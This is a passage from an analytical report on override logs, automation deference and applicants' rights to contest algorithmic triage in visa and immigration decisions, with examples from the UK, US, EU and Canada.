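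Analysts can test an explanation by changing the fact it gives and running the model again. If Leyla's score stays at 64 when the file shows a secure job, the missing confirmation probably didn't cause it. But the test can miss a real cause when either of two facts would produce the same result. If Leyla's city and occupation were each enough to send her file to the small queue, changing only one would leave it there, so analysts would have to change both.

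Simple if-then rules avoid much of this difficulty. When one triggers a referral, the software can record which rule applied and include its text, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason later. The officer would still need to know why officials adopted the rule and how often it is wrong.

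## What records of officers' agreement and disagreement can show

Practice files can show how officers respond to a wrong flag when they have little at stake. To learn what officers do with real applicants, an authority needs an *override log*, a record of when officers followed or departed from a recommendation, who did so and why. The percentage of recommendations that officers reject can be low either because the tool is accurate or because officers defer to it.

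### What to record

Suppose Leyla's consulate keeps such a log. Its software hides the score of 64, and doesn't show that the exit record is missing until the officer has written down a provisional view.

| What the log records | Entry for Leyla | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Output and version | Missing-exit flag and score of 64, from the September 2026 rules and model | Whether officers' decisions changed after someone altered the software |
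| What the officer saw, and when | Flag and border record at 10:14; score hidden | Whether the output could have influenced her |
| Provisional decision | Approve, at 10:09 | Whether she changed her mind after seeing the flag |
| Final decision | Approve, nine days later | Whether the flag survived her checks |
| Reasons | Boarding pass of 14 May and payslip disprove the overstay | Whether she relied on evidence or repeated the output |
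| Time spent | 16 minutes with the file open | Whether she had time to read the documents |
| Later review | Second officer agreed | Whether the decision was sound |

Leyla's approval isn't strictly an override, because the flag sent her file for checks without recommending an outcome. If the consulate counted every approved referral as an override, its officers would look more independent than they were. The log should also distinguish an officer who finds that a flag is false from one who accepts that the traveller overstayed but approves her anyway, because only the first has found a fault in the data.

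The recorded time is an imperfect measure of how carefully an officer reviewed an application. She may leave the file open while she answers the phone, or she may be experienced and read quickly. But if she refused a 12-page application 20 seconds after opening it, a supervisor should ask how she reached the decision.

Without later reviews, the log records what officers thought but not whether they were right. The authority has to choose cases for review at random and include cases where the officer agreed with the software. If it reviews only appeals, it will miss people who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. It will also miss mistaken approvals, because no applicant will appeal against one.

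### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose two authorities each receive 1,000 recommendations from their software, and officers reject 40 of them.

| | Accurate tool, careful officers | Poor tool, deferential officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers reject | 30 | 30 |
| Sound recommendations that officers reject | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
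| Mistakes in the final decisions | 20 | 180 |

The second authority has the same override rate as the first but makes nine times as many mistakes. A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because officers may be correcting a bad tool or rejecting good advice.

The real rates of disagreement mentioned earlier vary widely. Staff rejected at least five in six automated matches with airline passengers. Croydon's visa officers departed from 49% of red ratings but under 4% of green ones, and Allegheny County's hotline staff departed from about a third of "mandatory" labels. These figures can't show which staff were best at finding errors, because the tools made different kinds of mistakes and departing from their results had different consequences.

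Staff may also find errors and have nowhere to record them. The UK's border watchlist system, Helios, lets officers search records held in several systems, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. When Helios started in October 2024, officers could no longer have records corrected by the team that used to do it. They had to report mistakes to the data's owners but had no dedicated way to do so. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later reprimanded the Home Office over this.

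In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could not act on them, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the faulty records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form a year later, in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

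Before the error-reporting form existed, a count of formal error reports would have made the watchlist data in Helios look far better than they were. An override log could fail in the same way, although it would record responses to recommendations rather than errors in watchlist data.

### Tests that can separate accuracy from deference

An authority can ask a second officer to decide the same case without seeing the software's output. Suppose a tool has recommended refusing 400 applicants, and officers who saw the recommendations refused 90% of those applicants. If officers who didn't see the recommendations would have refused only 70%, the recommendations led to about 80 extra refusals. The comparison works only if both groups of officers have similar experience and enough time. The second officers also need some files that the tool didn't flag, or they will guess what it recommended.

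This test measures how much the software influenced officers' decisions, but not whether it improved them. The software may have alerted the first group to a forged document that the second group missed. A panel with more time could examine the files on which the officers disagreed and decide which group had the better evidence.

Override rates and second decisions on flagged files don't reveal cases that the software should have flagged but didn't. To find those cases, officers have to examine a random sample of unflagged files. In the queue described earlier, the system approved 88,600 applications automatically, and 400 of these merited refusal. A sample of 1,000 would contain about four or five of them. If officers found four, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 900, so a sample that size could reveal a serious failure but not measure a small one precisely.

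The most direct test of deference is to plant wrong flags and count how many officers reject. If they catch 140 of 200, their catch rate is 70%. The standard 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064,

or about 6 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 64% and 76%. Halving the margin would take about 800 planted errors. The margin also widens if a few officers judge most of the files, because their answers are not independent.

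The authority must include some sound recommendations too, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. With both results, it can estimate how often the real tool is wrong. Let *o* be the override rate in live cases, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, *f* the share of sound recommendations that they reject, and *e* the share of recommendations that are wrong. The overrides consist of wrong recommendations that officers caught and sound ones that they rejected by mistake:

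*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so *e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

If officers override 10% of live recommendations, catch 70% of planted errors and reject 2% of sound recommendations, then about 12% of the tool's recommendations are wrong. Officers miss about 35 of these errors in every 1,000 recommendations. If they instead reject 5% of sound recommendations, the estimated error rate falls to about 8%, so a small mistake in measuring how often officers reject sound recommendations can change the estimate considerably.

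The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If analysts plant only obvious errors, such as a wrong passport number, they will overestimate how well officers check the software.

Planting errors in real applications could harm applicants. If officers miss 30% of 200 planted wrong flags, 60 applicants could suffer unless somebody removes the flags before the decisions take effect. Invented files avoid this danger, but officers may recognise them and take more care than usual.

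### The UK's IPIC tool

The design of an override log can encourage officers to agree with an AI tool. This is one of the complaints against Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which British immigration enforcement staff use to find cases and decide what to do next.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) includes the Home Office's explanation of how IPIC works, given in a dispute over documents that the department did not want to release. The tool uses fixed rules to search a large pool of records for people who meet certain conditions, such as having no remaining barrier to a particular action. Managers can narrow the pool, and the tool lists the cases in order of priority, each with a recommended action. A caseworker then accepts the recommendation if she thinks the action is appropriate, or rejects it.

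Privacy International (2025), a charity that campaigns against the misuse of personal data, says the recommendations can cover detention, removal, voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and the denial of services.

Privacy International received documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. The charity's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

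Suppose a caseworker gets 40 recommendations in a day and doubts eight of them. If explaining each rejection takes four minutes, rejecting all eight will take her 32 minutes, while accepting them will take almost no time. She may still reject a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but she will be most tempted to accept one when she is unsure and checking would take even longer. Privacy International argues that targets and backlogs make staff still more likely to approve recommendations without proper scrutiny.

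Caseworkers have less time to change a decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one, which adds to the problem. If a caseworker wrongly rejects a recommendation to detain someone, a colleague can return to the case. Wrongly accepting it is more harmful, because the person may lose his liberty, but that mistake is harder to undo, at least within IPIC.

The unequal rule also makes the log less useful. The log shows why staff rejected a recommendation, but an acceptance may look the same whether they spent 20 minutes on the file or one second. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents people affected by the tool, told Privacy International that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. He also said officials used IPIC in decisions about people in detention.

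There is a practical reason to ask caseworkers to explain only their rejections of the tool's recommendations. If they keep writing that a rule recommends removing people who have pending appeals, the Home Office can correct the rule. It would learn much less about the tool's faults from explanations of routine agreement. But this doesn't explain why staff should have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

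### The Home Office's answer and the complaint

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations and that a caseworker always makes the final decision. It told the ICO that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. Staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and user guides encourage them to reject inappropriate ones. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens.

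That extra step gives the caseworker another chance to notice a mistake, which weakens the objection about the shorter time for reversing an acceptance. It would help most if she looked at the evidence again when entering the action, but would only take up time if she copied the recommendation from one screen to the other.

The Home Office also says that it tests the data and rules every year using random samples. These tests could uncover a faulty rule, but as the Home Office describes them, they don't measure whether caseworkers notice when a recommendation is wrong. Staff might accept almost any recommendation even if the rules were excellent.

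In November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's statements that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and did not profile people. It also agreed that the department could keep some details secret, because people might use them to avoid enforcement. But this was a freedom of information ruling, so the Commissioner had to decide what the Home Office must disclose, not whether caseworkers' involvement was meaningful under data protection law.

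Privacy International raised that question with the regulator on 18 August 2025, in a complaint arguing that human review of IPIC is inadequate and that some decisions may be solely automated, in breach of Article 22 of the UK GDPR. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls the unequal rules "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. The charity wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with the tool, or at least to make its use lawful.

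The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps decide whether people on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Staff used it for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The tool gives each person a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before they can switch to a handheld device. Staff can accept or reject the tool's recommendation, but Privacy International says staff have no wider discretion and the harm score appears to involve no meaningful human judgment.

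A log of these reviews could therefore show frequent overrides and still leave out the more important decision. If the score requires six months on an electronic tag, an officer who disagrees with the score may have no way to change it. The authority would need to record which parts of a result staff could change, as well as whether they changed them.

Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating the complaint. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, showed no outcome at the end of May 2026. The reprimand over Helios concerned a different system and did not settle the complaint. The ICO says that the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner on 30 September 2026, so any remaining decision now falls to the Commission.

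The regulator's wider handling of complaints has also drawn criticism. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that since February 2026 the regulator has sorted complaints partly by how much harm they allege. The Good Law Project and Open Rights Group say it will file many without investigating them. The regulator replies that its initial screening counts as an investigation. The IPIC complaint predates the new policy and concerns large numbers of vulnerable people. Both are reasons to expect more than a brief screening, but neither guarantees it.

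### The US detention tool

A change in the software can alter the override rate even if officers' decisions stay the same. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people. The earlier study of the tool found that officers disagreed with low-risk classifications more often than with high-risk ones.

In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders challenged the practice of ICE's New York office in *Velesaca v. Decker*. They said that from 2013 to June 2017 the office had released about 47% of people rated low-risk, but only 3% from then until September 2019. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the office's policy of refusing release to almost everyone.

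An invented example shows how such a change can affect a log. The old version of a tool recommends releasing 400 of 1,000 people and detaining 600. Officers detain 200 of the 400 and all 600 of the others, so they override 20% of the recommendations. A new version recommends detaining all 1,000. If officers still release the same 200 people, the override rate is again 20%, but every override is now a release instead of a detention. If they release only 30, the rate falls to 3% and the tool appears more accurate, but the rate has fallen only because officers are detaining more people.

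The log therefore needs to keep the tool's risk rating as well as its recommendation. After the change, an officer who detained a low-risk person would have been following the tool's recommendation but not its rating. A count of overrides would have missed these cases, which were the ones the New York lawsuit concerned.

Outsiders may not know that a tool exists, let alone which version staff are using. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a report by campaigners against such tools, found that the US homeland security department's public inventory of AI left out long-standing technologies that ICE used in enforcement. The report also found no evidence that the department monitored its AI programs for errors as they occurred, and could not tell how the department would define an error. Until the department defines one, a reviewer can count how often officers disagreed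 with the software but can't say how many of those disagreements corrected a mistake.

### How ETIAS treats approval and refusal

ETIAS would treat officers' decisions more evenly than IPIC does. The European Union's regulation requires the officer to record a justification whether she approves or refuses an application. If an Austrian officer reviews Marko's risk-indicator hit, she can't save time on paperwork by choosing one result over the other.

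Europol, the EU's police agency, is an exception. When its data produce a hit, it gives an opinion with reasons, under the same deadline and default as a consulted member state. Article 29(8) requires an officer who approves an application despite a negative opinion to record a justification. EU law sets no matching duty for an officer who refuses an application after a positive opinion.

An officer who follows a negative Europol opinion must still justify the refusal, so this imbalance is smaller than IPIC's. But she can repeat Europol's reasons. If she disagrees, she has to write her own answer to a police agency, and a supervisor may read it closely if the traveller later commits a crime.

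The extra duty is sensible because Europol may know about a serious danger that isn't visible in the application. A record of why the officer discounted the warning would help anyone investigating the decision. Legislators could keep this benefit and remove the imbalance by requiring her to explain how she assessed Europol's opinion, whichever way she decides.

An officer has to follow a negative opinion from another member state, so her agreement with it provides no evidence about deference. An analyst should leave these cases out of the override rate, along with refusals the law requires because of an entry ban or a stolen passport.

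Investigators would need more than the ETIAS log to test officers' judgment, because the regulation does not require the log to include a provisional decision or the result of a later quality review. They could not tell from the log whether an officer who agreed with a flag would have reached the same view without it.

### The cost of asking for equal reasons

IPIC requires caseworkers to give reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, which makes accepting easier. Requiring reasons for both would remove that advantage. It would also make a caseworker state what evidence supports detention before she accepts a recommendation to detain someone. Detention can do more harm than leaving a case for another day, so it's hard to defend requiring an explanation only when she rejects such a recommendation.

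Explaining accepted recommendations may take only a modest amount of time. If caseworkers accept 90,000 a year and spend one minute explaining each, they would spend 1,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. At three minutes each, the authority would need about three people.

The larger problem is that staff may write the same sentence every time, as some British visa officers did in their case notes. A compulsory box saying "recommendation reviewed and appropriate" would make the log look complete even if nobody had reviewed the case.

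An authority could ask for less writing but more specific information. For a routine action, the caseworker might name the document she checked and the fact that made the action appropriate. For detention or removal, she would write full reasons. She could reject a recommendation by choosing a common fault from a list, adding a note only if none fitted. She should have the same amount of time to change an acceptance as to change a rejection, which would require almost no extra resources.

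An agency could also require full reasons for a random tenth of acceptances. A caseworker who knows which files are in the sample before deciding may examine only those files carefully, while one who learns afterwards may invent a justification for something she barely checked. Choosing the sample afterwards is probably better because any file might be in it, but reviewers would have to compare her explanation with the evidence.

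Requiring officers to explain why they accept a recommendation, as they must when they reject one, may not reduce deference. The authority could test this by imposing the requirement on randomly chosen teams and planting the same wrong recommendations in every team's work. If the teams that had to explain acceptances caught no more errors than the others, the requirement would have improved the record without improving decisions.

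### Logs as surveillance of staff

A log of how long each decision takes and whether officers catch errors is also a detailed record of how they work. Managers could use it to find staff who need training or more time. They could also use it to demand faster decisions, which would encourage the deference to the AI that the log was meant to detect.

Setting a target for overrides would be no better. An officer who needed a 10% override rate could reject a few sound recommendations at the end of the month. An officer who feared punishment for missing planted errors could reject anything doubtful. Such rejections might protect some migrants if the tool recommends detention, but would lead to unnecessary refusals or delays if it recommends approval.

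Results for individual officers are also much less reliable than those for a whole office. Suppose 20 equally good officers each receive 10 of the 200 planted errors and have a 70% chance of catching each one. By luck alone, about three officers will catch five or fewer, and about three will catch nine or ten. A manager who ranked them by these results would punish some and praise others even though all 20 are equally good.

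A quality team could hold the test results and give managers figures for the office as a whole. If an officer consistently missed errors, the team could speak to her privately, and managers could examine named entries when someone complained about a particular decision. Staff representatives should know these rules before the tests begin, or officers may suspect that every unusual file is a test. The officer's name still has to stay in the case file, because a court reviewing a refusal may need to ask her what she checked.

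## Whether a refused applicant can find out and contest the model's part

Even a complete log can't help an applicant who doesn't know it exists. When the officer refused Leyla's first application, the letter mentioned doubts about her intention to leave, but not the score of 64 that had put her file in the stricter queue. To contest the score's part in the refusal, she would need four things.

| What she needs | What that means in Leyla's case | What happens without it |
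|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sentence saying that software referred her file | She doesn't know there is anything to ask about |
| The facts behind the result | The risk indicator, her matching details, the score and the threshold | She can correct only what the officer mentioned |
| A chance to answer | Time to send a second letter from her employer | A mistake stands until after the trip |
| A reviewer who can look behind the output | Someone with access to the rule and the data | The reviewer checks only the officer's reasons |

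A refusal letter can lawfully omit the model's referral, because the duty to give reasons applies to the officer's decision. If the officer refused Leyla's visa because her employer hadn't confirmed that her job would still be open, a letter giving that reason is accurate. A judge could agree that the evidence was incomplete and have no reason to ask why this officer had 17 minutes for the file when an officer in the general queue had six.

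A sound refusal is arguably sound however the file reached the officer. Leyla has no right to a careless examination, so learning about the queue might not get her a visa. How her file got there matters more if the referral relied on a false record, if the rule behind it discriminates unlawfully, or if the officer refused because of the score and found a reason afterwards. Leyla can't tell from the letter whether any of these is true. Someone whose case British enforcement staff found through IPIC may not even know the tool exists.

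### What Canadian applicants work out for themselves

Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, compared IRCC's impact assessment and the 2018 peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Only three topics were specifically about visitor visas, and they contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. The study's findings about visitor visas come from those posts, although New Canadian Media reports that the study drew on thousands.

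In these posts, people tried to infer the rules from each other's results. One person described a friend who planned to change planes in Canada on the way to Japan, with a layover of about four hours. An officer refused him a transit visa because his finances were insufficient for the trip. He had declared only 1,500 Canadian dollars of his money because he thought the form asked only about the layover. The refusal letter didn't say how much he should have shown. Other users advised applicants to prove that they owned property or had leave from work, and to avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate.

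Das and colleagues describe three imbalances between the official account and the applicants' experience:

- *Epistemic asymmetry* is unequal knowledge of how decisions work. Reviewers can inspect a clear decision tree, while applicants guess how much money is enough.
- *Jurisdictional asymmetry* is unequal exposure to delay and scrutiny, depending on where people come from. IRCC describes a uniform procedure, but applicants suspect that their passport, their visa office or an American visa affects how it treats them.
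- *Temporal-relational asymmetry* concerns what waiting does to people's lives. IRCC rated the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but one pregnant applicant wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, and a visa in January would have come too late.

The posts are good evidence that some applicants don't understand their refusals, but we can't learn much from them about the triage software. The posters rarely mentioned algorithms and couldn't know how the software had sorted their files. They may have suspected that nationality mattered when it didn't. People with a refusal or a long wait probably post more often than people whose visas arrive on time, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. At least one of the quoted posts came from someone with a job offer who wanted a permit rather than a visitor visa. Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative.

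Even a detailed refusal letter cannot show an applicant a pattern of bias across many decisions. New Canadian Media reports that a parliamentary committee investigated study permits in 2022, after approval rates for French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. According to New Canadian Media, no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven results.

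### Refusals prepared with Chinook

Chinook, which IRCC has used since 2018 to show officers condensed versions of applications, drew similar complaints before the triage system attracted much attention. Das and colleagues report that lawyers objected to standard refusal phrases that had little connection to the evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI, and makes no decisions.

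In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant raised the use of Chinook before the Federal Court. The judge accepted that software had helped assemble the material, but found that an officer had made the decision. He considered that the court had to decide if the refusal was reasonable on the record, whether or not the officer had used AI. He upheld the refusal.

The test of reasonableness comes from *Vavilov* (2019), in which the Supreme Court required officials' decisions to be transparent, intelligible and justified. An applicant can therefore win without proving anything about the software. Cassandra Fultz, of the firm DF Immigration, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals stating only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the evidence. A court could set aside such a refusal whether a person or software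 wrote it. But if the reasons are adequate, the court has little reason under this test to investigate what Chinook displayed or left out.

Refused applicants now get more of the officer's reasoning. In July 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began attaching officers' decision notes to refusal letters for visitor visas and some other temporary permits, though not at first for every application. If the officer wrote "no proof of employment" and the applicant had uploaded a letter from her employer, she can point to that letter.

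Applicants can learn much less about triage from the notes. IRCC hides the software's analysis from visitor visa officers, so they can't record it in the document Leyla receives. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that in thousands of cases she had seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, said that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple entry showing whether automated triage played a role, and that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification.

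IRCC says refused applicants get written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. That may be enough when an officer has overlooked a document or relied on a false statement. New Canadian Media cites a *Toronto Star* report about a woman whose application for permanent residence failed after a review in which generative AI had invented details of her job. IRCC says officers may not use such tools to decide applications. An applicant can recognise and disprove an invented job duty if it appears in the reasons, but she can't contest a triage tier that nobody mentions. If reconsideration fails, most of Ziaie Moayyed's clients can only go to the Federal Court, which is expensive.

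### What an ETIAS refusal would have to explain

EU law gives applicants a stronger starting point, because an ETIAS refusal must include facts as well as a legal ground. In *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, Csatlós (2024) describes how the officer would select a ground from a list, then fill in a field with the relevant facts and additional reasoning. The software won't generate the refusal letter until the officer has written something in that field, but the officer could still enter a stock sentence.

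Csatlós separates grounds for refusal based on what the applicant did, or what a database records, from those based on a prediction. If Marko's passport is on a list of stolen documents, or he ignored a request for papers, the officer can name the record or the missed deadline. If a risk indicator flagged him and the officer then refused him as an illegal-immigration risk, Csatlós argues that the refusal letter must explain how his details matched the profile and why the officer concluded that he in particular was a risk. A general description of ETIAS on a public website would not be enough.

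A letter that said only "illegal-immigration risk" wouldn't tell Marko what had counted against him. A fuller letter might say that he matched an indicator based on his age, city and trade, and that nothing on his form showed he had steady work. He couldn't deny being a 26-year-old electrician from Niš, but he could send payslips and argue that the profile was weak evidence about him.

Csatlós relies on EU case law under which the reasons for a decision must let a person decide whether to go to court and let the court check whether the decision is lawful. She plausibly concludes that the profile belongs among those reasons, because without it neither Marko nor the judge could see how the suspicion began. But the ETIAS regulation sets few standards for the quality of the reasons, and no court has tested her argument on an ETIAS refusal. Austria could reply that the profile only started the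 examination and that the officer's own assessment contains all the reasons for the decision.

Even a full explanation might not give Marko a way to change the profile. He would appeal in Austria under Austrian law, but the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex writes the indicators, and Csatlós considers them beyond a member state's jurisdiction. An Austrian court might annul his refusal without changing the indicator, which could then flag other electricians from Niš.

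The conflict is harder when national security is involved, because member states may withhold classified information and each decides largely for itself what threatens its security. If Austria had to consult Slovenia, and Slovenia gave a negative opinion based on intelligence, the Austrian officer would have to refuse Marko and might be unable to tell him why. Marko would also find the accusation hard to rebut. Csatlós notes that a state can expel an EU citizen on public-security grounds only if the person's own conduct poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, but a potential threat may be enough to keep out someone from outside the EU.

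The Court of Justice has limited this secrecy in some cases. *ZZ* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds. The Court held that he had to be told at least the essence of the grounds against him. But he was an EU citizen, so Marko couldn't be certain of the same protection.

### What the Court of Justice requires for automated scores

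When Csatlós wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since recognised one, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

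An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna city council declined to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to provide the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

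The Court of Justice of the European Union required the firm to describe the "procedure and principles" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The firm didn't have to hand over its algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. The explanation has to enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment suggests that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

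For Leyla, such an explanation might read: "The model used your age, city and occupation. Without the eight points for your occupation, your score would have been 56, below the threshold of 60." If the consulate had recorded the wrong occupation, she could show that the mistake had changed her queue, without needing to see the full model.

If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A visa authority could do the same with a secret risk rule. But the case concerned a company's trade secrets and other people's data, and governments may have wider powers to protect security information.

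Leyla would first have to show that the right to an explanation applies to her. It covers decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR treats as automated. Since *SCHUFA*, these include scores on which somebody else "draws strongly", according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an analysis by the law firm Arthur Cox. Leyla would therefore need evidence that the officer drew strongly on her score before she could get the explanation that might contain that evidence. She could request a copy of her personal data, which should include the score unless an exception applies, but she would learn little from the number 64 alone.

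The procedure can also be too slow to help an applicant like Leyla, who wanted to travel for two weeks. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the victory in the Austrian court and the ruling in Luxembourg.

### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act would help with the problem of proof, because it also covers decisions that a person makes. It applies when an authority bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A separate article requires the authority to tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

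The authority could still dispute that it had decided "on the basis of" the output. Leyla's officer might say that she refused the application only because of the employer's letter, especially if the consulate had hidden the score from the officer. To learn about the queue, Leyla would naturally ask about the system's role in the whole procedure, but a court would have to decide whether Article 86 covers a referral that the officer never saw. EU or national law can also restrict the right, which matters in security cases. Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation but doesn't create a new appeal.

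The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The postponed rules for migration tools don't apply until December 2027, so anyone who invoked the right before then would probably be told that no visa tool yet counted as high-risk. The Act also puts the registration of high-risk migration systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, so an applicant couldn't look up the tool there.

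### Which details applicants could exploit

Authorities say that people who know the rules will adapt their applications to them. IRCC says it keeps its triage rules internal to prevent fraud. Ordinary administrative guidance raises the same worry. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, found that British staff who reviewed refusals had no written policy on which urgent cases to decide first. Inspectors heard that applicants might exploit published guidance, but thought consistent treatment was unlikely without it.

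The worry is justified for facts that an applicant can easily misstate. Under the British rules of 2020, one test for the simpler queue was whether the trip cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income. An applicant who knew this could have left the hotel out of her budget. But she could not change her age to avoid a risk indicator, and a person who learns that a border record confused her with someone else gains only the chance to correct it.

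| Detail | Could an applicant exploit it? | What a refused applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the file | Hardly | Ask for an explanation |
| A database record matched her | Rarely, unless it reveals an investigation | Show that the record is wrong or belongs to someone else |
| Her age or nationality counted | Only with forged documents | Argue that the rule discriminates |
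| Her job or income counted | Yes, if nobody verifies it | Correct a mistake in the data |
| Exact thresholds and combinations | Yes | Ask a court or regulator to check them |
| Watchlist entries and secret sources | Yes, a suspect could learn of the interest in him | Learn the essence of the allegation, or have a judge examine it |

An authority could disclose the details in the first three rows in most cases without helping anyone cheat. For jobs and incomes, it could tell a refused applicant in a letter what it had recorded about her, without revealing the value that would have put her in another queue. One letter would reveal little of the rule, but a visa agent who collected 500 could piece together much more, so the risk grows with the number of refusals. Regular changes to the rules would reduce that risk, because a threshold worked out from last year's letters might no longer apply.

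Secrecy doesn't stop people from adapting their applications. Das and colleagues warn that applicants who guess at hidden criteria may present their circumstances strategically or misrepresent them. Officers then have more to verify, and later applicants wait longer. People with unusual cases are also less likely to get useful advice, because it is harder for them to find somebody similar online.

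### What reviews and overturn rates can show

An explanation helps only if someone can act on it. Britain replaced many immigration appeals with *administrative review*, in which Home Office staff check a refusal for mistakes, usually for a fee of £80. Applicants could once appeal 17 kinds of decision to an independent tribunal, but the Immigration Act 2014 reduced that to four. Only certain visit visa refusals qualify for administrative review, so if the Home Office refused Leyla's trip to Manchester, she would probably have to reapply or seek judicial review. Applicants who do qualify can challenge the refusal, but the choice of queue is not on the list of decisions they can challenge.

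During the inspection that Tuckett published, someone suggested to inspectors that the overturn rate, the share of reviews in which the applicant succeeds, shows how good the original decisions were. The inspectors thought this was true only if the reviews are sound and dissatisfied applicants see them as an efficient and effective remedy.

A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Two visa offices each refuse 1,000 people. The first is wrong in 50 cases and the second in 150. At each office, 100 people ask for a review, 40 of whom were wrongly refused, and reviewers correct 20 of those mistakes. Both offices overturn 20% of the refusals they review, but 30 wrongful refusals remain at the first and 130 at the second.

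The evidence on the quality of the British reviews is mixed. Inspectors examined 114 decisions by the main review unit and had concerns about the reasoning in only one. But in its own routine checks from March 2024 to June 2025, the unit rated about 79% of decisions satisfactory, against a target of 90%. Reviewers could generally consider only the evidence the original officer had seen. A 2019 inspection found reviews "of little or no value" where a refusal depended on whether the officer believed the applicant. Leyla's refusal was of that kind, and a risk score is most likely to matter when an officer is unsure whether to believe the applicant. A low overturn rate for such refusals could simply mean that reviewers had no new evidence to consider.

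Other mistakes go uncounted because reviews take so long. The Home Office originally promised an answer within 28 days, but reviews of overseas refusals that finished in June 2025 had taken 207 days on average. A student whose course starts in September may reapply or go elsewhere instead of waiting, and then no reviewer will record the first refusal as a mistake, even if it was wrong. When the unit does find that an overseas refusal should be reconsidered, it returns the file to the office that made the decision, sometimes to the same officer.

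A high overturn rate would also be ambiguous, because it could come from careless officers or from careful reviewers and well-prepared applicants. As with override logs, the Home Office would need a random sample that included unchallenged refusals, and its reviewers would need to be free to ask applicants for evidence that the first officer did not request.
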